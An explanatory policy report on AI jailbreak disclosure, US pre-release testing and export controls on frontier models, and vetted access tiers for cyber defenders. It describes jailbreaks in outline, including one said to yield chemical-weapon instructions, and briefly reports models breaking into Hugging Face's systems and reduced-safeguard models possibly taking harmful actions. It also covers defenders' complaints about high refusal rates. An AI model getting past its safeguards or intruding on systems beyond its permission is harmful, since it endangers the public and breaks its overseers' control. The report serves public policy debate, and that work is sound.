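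In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the company's model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google has said that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because a developer can sometimes block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

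The main complaint about existing programmes is secrecy. Both OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers to discuss a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. The developers also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that the researchers can't see.

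Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, without signing such an agreement, though the programme pays nothing. Researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that pressure over Fable 5 led Anthropic to open this channel, since biological weapons are hardly less dangerous.

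Anthropic's disclosure rules are somewhat inconsistent. It publishes flaws it finds in other people's software after a fixed number of days, whether or not there is a patch, but it can keep a biological jailbreak of its own model secret permanently. The details of such a jailbreak might help someone build a weapon, which is a reason to withhold the prompts and answers, but not the fact that the jailbreak existed or how long it took to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division.

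In one respect, jailbreaks should be easier to disclose than software flaws. When a developer improves a classifier on its own servers, every user gets the repair at once, so there is no patch gap. But a technique may also work on other companies' models, and publishing it after the first repair would expose the models that are still vulnerable.

For that reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, warn all the affected developers together and arrange publication after a limited embargo. They cite CERT/CC as an example. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, though it depends on developers choosing to respond. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he knows the problem well and might also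 gain work from a clearinghouse.

### Adoption so far

Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed the CJS scale in August and urged other developers to join in, but there is little sign that it has become a standard. OpenAI used its own criteria for serious jailbreaks when it tested Astra in September. Anthropic had published CJS only as an early draft, which it planned to improve with its partners.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a jailbreak rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A scale from the Forum would have broader backing than Anthropic's, but AI companies would still own it.

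## Pre-release testing and export controls in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to set up voluntary pre-release testing of AI models with strong hacking abilities. Ten days later, before that programme existed, the Commerce Department used export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

The Trump administration had until then favoured fast development over regulation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change in early May, when the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Trump was due to sign the executive order later that month but called off the ceremony at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that several technology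 executives had objected to the draft. The narrower order he eventually signed gave the government 30 days with a model, instead of the 90 in a leaked earlier version.

### The executive order

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), introduces the term "covered frontier model" without defining it. It gives a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting White House officials and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body such as the standards agency NIST.

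The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

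The 30 days in the order are the period before the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as the period before its release. The order doesn't set how long the partners must have the model before the public does. A developer that used the full 30 days and then gave its partners a month to repair their software would have to finish the model about two months before selling it.

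The order also calls for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, and how the government may use a model during early access. The limits on use matter because a model that writes good exploits could also help the NSA spy on other countries.

A separate section created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It is meant to check the flaws that organisations find, decide which patches should come first, and coordinate searches so that organisations don't all scan the same code. Maintainers who are receiving thousands of AI-written reports could use this help. The section also directs CISA to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. Project Glasswing had mostly left out organisations like these.

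The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, and said it was already receiving reports of flaws. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for records about the programme. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that the White House did not name any participating company, and that the clearinghouse appears to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without another extension. In August the Senate voted to extend the protections from 30 September to 11 December, but the House had left them out of its own spending bill.

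Under the last clause of the order's section on frontier models, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. The clause doesn't take away powers that agencies already have under other laws, such as export laws.

### The shutdown of 12 June

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
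| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for about 19. Bove (2026), in Fortune, described this period as two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described it as roughly three.

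The trouble began when Amazon researchers jailbroke Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in several calls with senior officials that the jailbreak was narrow.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Protect Democracy's complaint also gives the 90-minute figure, but Anthropic's statement mentions no deadline, so the figure is less certain than the date. A Reuters report in the Miami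 Herald also indicates that the administration first contacted Anthropic that Friday, which would have given the company less than a day to respond to the national security concern.

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for Americans too.

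According to Reuters, the letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. Both accounts can be right, since the letter could have named a danger without giving evidence. Anthropic said the government had offered its evidence of a jailbreak only verbally, and the company had to work out which report had prompted the order.

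### Export law and a model that stays at home

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), gives the fullest public account of the legal basis, although the members were asking him to confirm it. They understood that the department had acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 by sending an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Sending such a letter is much faster than writing a rule for a whole industry, and the department need not publish it. The members cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which deals with military intelligence uses and matches the reason Reuters found in the department's letter.

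The members asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering the shutdown. They also asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 law requires before the government controls an "emerging technology". They requested answers by 26 June.

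It is also unclear whether the export regulations cover this situation. Fable 5 runs on servers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners, so a user in Paris receives answers but never the model's parameters. Reddie, who studies technology and security at the University of California, Berkeley, describes this as sending a capability abroad while the technology stays at home. The ban on access by foreigners inside the United States relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which giving a foreign national controlled technical knowledge counts as exporting it. To apply that rule to Fable 5, the department has to treat using a model as equivalent to receiving the knowledge behind it.

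An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds that export controls do not fit access to AI models well. A model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access of this kind does not count as a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the category for model parameters was to come from a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025.

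Anthropic complied and negotiated, which was the quickest way to get its product back. But this left the government's reading of the law unsettled, and another company could face the same kind of letter.

### What Anthropic promised

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The permission covered the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Reddie describes those organisations as major US companies and government agencies. Protect Democracy notes in its complaint that the government published neither their names nor how it chose them. Fable 5 stayed offline for a few more days.

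When the department lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic published four commitments:

- for models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them;
- it will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and misuse, share its threat reports before publication and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse;
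- it will provide research teams and computing power for joint work;
- it will help to develop a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick described the agreement a little differently. According to Cyber Security News (2026), he credited Anthropic with agreeing to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on "release protocols" for current and future models. Giving testers early access leaves the decision to release a model with Anthropic, but a release protocol might give the government some say in it, depending on what the two sides meant by the term.

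It isn't clear how much Anthropic's new classifier changed the government's view. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the original safeguards, it is hard to see why another part of the department had treated them as a national security emergency. The episode also led Anthropic to develop a severity scale for jailbreaks.

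### The restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI faced similar pressure. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it confirmed leaks that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk analysis company Stratfor, reported that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration. OpenAI accepted the arrangement for this release but objected to making it the default.

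OpenAI's objection is fair, although the company has a commercial interest in selling its models widely. If officials approve each model's first customers, they also decide which businesses get to use it before their competitors do. That goes further than the executive order, which describes developers and the government choosing partners together under a framework that did not yet exist in June.

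The government apparently got what it wanted from OpenAI without a public order or a licence requirement. OpenAI had seen a competitor lose its best model in an evening two weeks earlier, and this probably affected the negotiations. Between the two events, Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the Fable 5 ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI in practice.

### The framework of August

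The agencies' 60-day deadline was 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went over the finished version with a larger group of companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it.

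| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| The executive order | Public |
| The tests of cyber ability and the threshold for a covered model | Classified; developers and researchers may see them "as appropriate" |
| The framework's text, including the terms of government access | Not classified, but unpublished; shown to participating companies |
| The list of participants and the way trusted partners are chosen | Unpublished |

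The official did not claim that secrecy law required the third of these, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Research groups and journalists have identified some of the companies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, at the time of the August meeting, the administration had not identified the models likely to be covered or said when testing would begin. A company that attends a meeting about a voluntary programme has not necessarily agreed to hand over its next model.

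The framework's treatment of open-weight models is also uncertain. Axios' sources said these models came up at the meeting but gave no details. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering models whose developers keep their code private. If open-weight models are excluded, that would be a large gap, since a government test is most useful before a release that nobody can reverse.

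Allied governments also don't know how the framework will treat them, and Axios could not establish whether any would count as trusted partners. Britain's AISI has tested several American models before or soon after their release, including Fable 5. If the US government gets each covered model first, AISI may have to wait. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework rules out sharing models with other governments altogether.

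The public may be getting less information from the government's existing tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect.

### Attempts to see the rules

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It asked for the framework's text, the terms, the participants, the legal authority and the way the government decides who gets access, but not for the classified tests or the threshold. It sued on 1 September, arguing that the records would lose much of their value if they arrived after several more models had gone through the process.

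The same month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Semafor reported that pressure had grown after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI released Astra. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but had declined to produce key documents by early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

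In mid-October, six weeks after Astra's release, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. The order doesn't require the NSA to announce when it designates a model, so a designation might never become public. OpenAI published its reasons for calling Astra Critical, so outsiders could point out where the evidence fell short of the definition. They can't check a government rating this way if they don't know the threshold, the result or whether a rating exists.

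Congress had begun to consider a broader law around the time of the order. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft from June that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before they introduce a bill, so the draft has no legal force.

### Vetting and secrecy

There is a good case for government testing. A government tester earns nothing from a model's release, unlike the companies that grade their own models, and may know from intelligence work which abilities foreign hackers lack. Early access lets agencies start fixing their own systems before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic wrote on the evening of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law.

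Some of the secrecy is sensible. Developers can't train a model on test questions they have never seen, which avoids the contamination that makes some public benchmarks hard to trust. They would also find it harder to tune a model to score just below an undisclosed threshold. A published list of the abilities that worry the NSA might help a foreign intelligence service.

None of this applies to the framework's ordinary procedures, because an attacker would gain very little from learning which companies take part, how long a review lasts, or how a hospital can apply to become a trusted partner. Protect Democracy's complaint is a strongly worded plaintiff's document that calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". But its most important fact, that the government is withholding an unclassified framework, comes from the White House official's remark.

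Large companies benefit from the secrecy. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Three leading developers could comment on the draft rules and plan around them. A new company has to guess whether the rules will apply to its model and how much time to allow for a review. Customers also don't know whether their competitors are already trusted partners.

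An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any threshold, public or classified, is only a rough way to decide which models need attention, because developers can make a model more capable after its main training. It says a good system would also look for such changes, consider how the developer will release the model, and collect incident reports. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, did much better in AISI's tests after an upgrade. The framework may require a second review in such cases, but the public can't check whether it does.

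### Was the June order arbitrary?

The June order looks arbitrary mainly because Anthropic could reproduce the Amazon findings with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The department took no action against those models. Chinese military intelligence would hardly need an American model to find flaws that a Chinese one can find. Anthropic also says the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so the company was not avoiding scrutiny.

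Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and officials may have known something they couldn't share. A sudden order is defensible if a few days' delay could cause serious harm. But in that case officials should have told Anthropic what the harm was, in the letter or a private briefing, because its engineers were best placed to prevent it.

The jailbreak also explains the action against Fable 5 better than the action against Mythos 5, which had no cyber classifiers to bypass. The department may have included Mythos 5 because the two products share an underlying model. That is a simple way to define an item for export purposes, but it treated a public product with a suspected weakness and a restricted defensive tool as the same risk.

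Suspicion of a political motive comes from an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Anthropic wanted extra limits on military use of its models, contract talks broke down, and in March the department declared the company a supply-chain risk (Fortune, 2026). Protect Democracy argues that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies for refusing certain uses of their technology and shouldn't be trusted to act in good faith.

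Several facts suggest that the June order was not revenge. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Glasswing. The department lifted the controls in 18 days, and the administration also put pressure on OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel over the models in question. However, Lutnick said after lifting the controls that the government had worked to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests, a phrase vague enough to cover almost any demand. The public evidence doesn't show a political motive, though published criteria would have made it much easier to rule one out.

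### The cost to defenders

More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hindering legitimate defensive work, according to Cyber Security News. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had also weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

The immediate damage was probably smaller than this suggests. The directive did not affect Anthropic's other models, so Glasswing's partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview, which was only a little weaker than Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been available to ordinary customers for only three days, and its classifiers already sent much of their security work to Opus 4.8, which stayed online.

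The lasting harm is that defenders outside the United States now know they can lose access to a model within hours. A foreign bank or power company that builds its security work around an American model has to plan for that, perhaps by keeping a weaker model it can run itself. This makes the American head-start schemes less useful to the allies they are supposed to protect and gives those allies a reason to look for alternatives.

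### How voluntary is it?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. Just Security came close to the opposite conclusion from the order's text, arguing that the administration could not impose mandatory licensing without a supporting statute and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt.

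Courts can stop a government action only if a company is willing to challenge it. A developer that sues might win after months without its main product, while one that negotiates might be able to offer it again within three weeks. Most companies would negotiate, especially if they expected to need the same officials' goodwill for their next model. The framework can therefore be legally voluntary but very hard to refuse. How hard depends partly on whether the Commerce Department would send another export letter to a developer that declined a review, a question the department has not had to answer publicly.

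A statute could limit that power as well as confirm it. It could require the government to give a company its reasons and a chance to fix the problem before a shutdown, except in real emergencies. It could also let the company appeal to someone other than the officials who ordered the shutdown. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it asked for rules in law that apply equally to all leading developers. Its support is partly self-interested, because large companies can comply with such rules more easily than small ones. But a small developer would have even more to gain from a right to know why the government had blocked its model.

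## Daybreak and other access programmes for vetted defenders

Public models usually refuse to provide a working exploit, whether a penetration tester or a criminal asks for it. OpenAI and Anthropic loosen the safeguards for security professionals who prove who they are. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak.

### What each level of Daybreak allows

OpenAI sets these terms in its guide to the programme:

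| | Standard use | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have it | Any customer | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals |
| General models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Those four, Astra and newer models |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after a further approval |
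| Intended work | Reviewing and patching code, planning for threats | Sorting vulnerability reports, analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking patches | Penetration testing, writing exploits, vulnerability research |

Blue loosens restrictions much less than Red does. It removes the filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Red adds access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

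OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests on advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about it.

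OpenAI wrote this test, which measures whether a model complies with a request, not whether its answer works. The 2.0% result is also weak evidence about the more ordinary work that Blue is meant for. Sol under Blue even beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, which consists of writing exploits, under the standard limit of 300 turns. Refusals evidently depend a lot on how a request presents the task.

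### From one pilot to two tiers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the original pilot on 5 February, the day the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and a few organisations could get more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for defenders.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described plans to expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users at the highest levels got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could look for flaws in a program without its source code. In May, The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) reported that OpenAI had launched Daybreak, which offered three levels of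 access to GPT-5.5.

OpenAI replaced those levels with Blue and Red on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models. At that point OpenAI said approved individuals could get access to either tier, but its current rules don't let individuals apply for Red.

Astra made the difference between the tiers more important. OpenAI had planned to extend the model's advanced cyber abilities to Blue users after the first testers, but it was still working on this in late November. Blue users also get standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, so the models with safeguards loosened for them are falling behind the ones OpenAI sells to everyone.

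According to OpenAI's system card, the company also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

### Two applicants

An independent researcher who looks for flaws in open-source programs must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. She must also register two secure ways of signing in, one of them a physical security key. The key works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect anything a thief could reuse. OpenAI then turns off passwords, codes sent by text message and ordinary account recovery, so if she loses all her keys she may never get back into her account. She also has to pass an identity check, and OpenAI may still reject her.

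If OpenAI approves her for Blue, she still has to switch Daybreak on before anything changes. She can then use GPT-6 Sol to confirm suspected flaws or analyse malware, but only on systems she owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. A copy of an open-source program on her own computer should qualify.

A defender using Astra faces the same safeguards as any other customer, whether Daybreak is on or off. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes a public version that reviews code and patches flaws but does not write even a proof-of-concept exploit, a small demonstration that a flaw is real. Overloaded maintainers are more likely to act on a report that comes with proof, so she may have to write the demonstration herself.

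A bank with its own penetration testers has more options. It applies as an organisation, describes its work and names the OpenAI account it will use. Red requires a separate approval with stronger checks. If the bank gets that approval, an administrator turns Daybreak on only for the testers' group or a particular internal project.

The testers can then use Astra with fewer refusals to attack the bank's own systems and write exploits for the flaws they find. Some safeguards remain even under Red. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval, and the bank's software can reach the model only from approved network addresses.

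The bank may not build Red into its customer app, share it with a supplier or attack the supplier's servers without permission. Without the ban on resale, one approved company could pass the model on to hundreds of customers OpenAI has never checked. A large contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to offer a single level of access. Since 6 October, Anthropic has had three:

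| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Work allowed | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

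All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, the test of long attacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The independent researcher could therefore get a loosened version of Anthropic's best cyber model, while OpenAI offers her loosened versions only of weaker models. Anthropic instead controls the risk of giving her access by limiting the tasks she can use the model for, and reserves exploit development for the higher tiers.

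Anthropic is also more specific about what applicants must prove. For Red Team Access, the bank would need evidence of a serious security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty at least a year old. It would have to name the testing team and its lead, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and provide certifications, published research or an edited test report. It would also have to confirm that it runs background checks and controls the testers' devices. A small testing firm can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference.

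Some uses are banned in every tier, including extortion and attacks that knock a service offline. Anthropic normally records members' activity to look for misuse.

### A patch without a prompt

Many organisations will never have a security team to vet, so both companies have begun offering customers a model's results without access to the model.

Claude Security, the scanning service that Anthropic moved to Mythos 5 in August, lets customers choose a collection of code for the model to read. The model returns a list of flaws, each with a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. Customers can't give the scanning model instructions. For help with repairs, they use whichever Claude models they already have.

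A product that accepts only code and returns only a fix lowers the risk because an attacker can't steer the model and has little to reword after a refusal. Abuse is also easier to spot, because the developer knows exactly what the model should be doing. Anyone who steals the account gets a scanner, which is much less useful than an assistant that will write exploits.

The scanner could still help an attacker, since a suggested patch shows where the flaw is. Anthropic says the service is for code that customers own, but anyone can copy an open-source program and claim to maintain it. The attacker would then have to write the exploit without the Mythos models, and their largest lead is in writing exploits.

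Anthropic applies the same reasoning to companies that want to sell services built on its vetted models. In a managed service, the company's own staff operate the model and review the results before the customer sees them. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, the customer uses software built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. In October Anthropic was not yet considering applications for constrained products. It now accepts them, but only for defensive work and with data retention turned on. Products that let customers prompt the model are not yet eligible.

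OpenAI has a similar partner programme. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists consultancies such as Accenture and security companies such as CrowdStrike, which use the models on their customers' behalf without giving them access. This lets OpenAI vet a few dozen partners instead of thousands of customers, but a careless partner could put many customers at risk.

### Tying access to capability

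Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that refusals and access controls can't stop attackers who run their own models, so defenders need strong hacking agents too. They propose testing every version of such an agent on standard measures of offensive skill. Each version's score would place it in a release tier that determines where and how it may run.

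The dangerous agents would stay inside audited copies of real systems, cut off from the public internet, with records that nobody can secretly alter. Developers would use the agents' findings to build patches, tests and separate defensive agents, and would release only those. Daybreak Red is looser because it lets approved customers use the offensive model itself on live systems they have permission to test.

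The proposal depends on tests that keep up with the models. Zhuo and colleagues listed 28.9% as the best result on CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws. About four months later, in June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Restricting an agent to defence may also be hard, because finding the cause of a flaw provides much of the information an attacker needs.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, start from the principle that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous or more consequential. Tier 1 covers limited models for learning, which anyone could download. Tier 2 covers research and development, with more identity checks as capability rises. Tier 3 covers the strongest systems, available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes. A system gets the highest tier that any of four measures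 gives it:

*tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, use and safety)*

For example, a model with scores of 2, 3, 1 and 2 goes into Tier 3 because it can act for long periods on its own. The low scores don't offset the high one. The rule is cautious, but it could restrict access to a weak agent just because it works unsupervised.

Toh and Jain's scheme classifies whole systems, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly restrict particular abilities. Astra would probably belong in Tier 3, which would rule out selling it to the public even if it reliably refused harmful requests. The public would lose many harmless uses, from writing software to answering letters, but the restriction wouldn't depend on refusals that someone may eventually bypass.

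They also want public bodies to assign the tiers. They concede that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and say that a broad Tier 2 and some access for vetted researchers would reduce this concentration but not eliminate it.

### Who decides who may defend themselves?

The "kingmakers" complaint about Glasswing applies to both companies' programmes. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets them make money from dangerous capabilities while they consider going public. Both companies also sell security products, so a company that makes a rival scanner has to ask a competitor for access.

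In April OpenAI replied that it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and more automatic checks over time. The identity check for individuals fits that promise quite well, but the rest of the process does not yet. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a vague criterion.

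Anthropic's lists of evidence are closer to objective criteria, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Neither company's published rules include an appeal to anyone outside the company.

Public control could help with the conflict of interest, as Toh and Jain suggest, but it wouldn't guarantee openness. The US government already helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier, and it has not published its own rules for choosing trusted partners.

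Outsiders also have little data to judge either company's decisions. OpenAI's figure of "thousands" of individuals was a plan for expansion, and the programmes' public pages give no approval rates. In one of the few accounts from an applicant, the writer of the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved for Anthropic's programme that afternoon. Such quick approval is convenient for honest researchers but leaves too little time to investigate an applicant in depth.

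### Small teams and poorer countries

Small teams can still get some help. Individuals can apply for the lower tier at both companies, and some of OpenAI's help goes directly to open-source projects. Its Patch the Planet initiative, founded with the security company Trail of Bits, pays experts to check flaws and patches before maintainers see them. More than 30 projects had signed up by June, and an initial five-day effort produced dozens of accepted patches. OpenAI cited research which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

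The higher tiers still favour organisations with paperwork. A skilled tester who works alone can't get Red or Red Team Access, and a two-person firm that opened six months ago may not meet Anthropic's age requirement. Relaxing these rules, however, would let in some criminals who set up a company just to apply.

Poorer countries have a harder time getting access. OpenAI's government partners are nearly all rich. By 22 June it had set up partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, and it already worked with Britain and the United States. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

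A government that can seize a company's account is a danger. But under the rule, an honest hospital or power company may lose access because of its government's laws, even though the criminals attacking it need no approval. International consultancies in the partner programmes could serve some of these organisations, if they can afford the fees.

### Stolen accounts and bad intentions

A verified account is worth stealing, and attackers already steal API keys, which let software use AI models. Hardware keys make stolen passwords much less useful, but they don't protect against malware on the user's computer or a dishonest employee. Anthropic makes members replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived ones. It limits Red Team Access to people on the named team.

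Limits on the number of users help less than they seem to. Suppose thieves take over one in a thousand vetted users' accounts each year. A team of 75 would have one theft about every 13 years on average, but a hundred such teams would have seven or eight a year between them. The developers therefore also have to detect misuse after they approve users, which is why both restrict customers' ability to opt out of data retention.

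Harm can also occur when the user is honest, because a model with reduced safeguards may itself take a harmful action. OpenAI acknowledges this risk and advises customers to run security work in isolated environments. It also encourages them to set up a separate automatic review of risky actions before the model carries them out.

An applicant's identity is weak evidence of intent. One of the students in the Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic disrupted had interned at a security company and might have looked like a good applicant. Anthropic bans any request with stated malicious intent, but few criminals will state it. Verification does make abuse riskier, because the developer knows whom to report, but this matters less to spies whose own government protects them.

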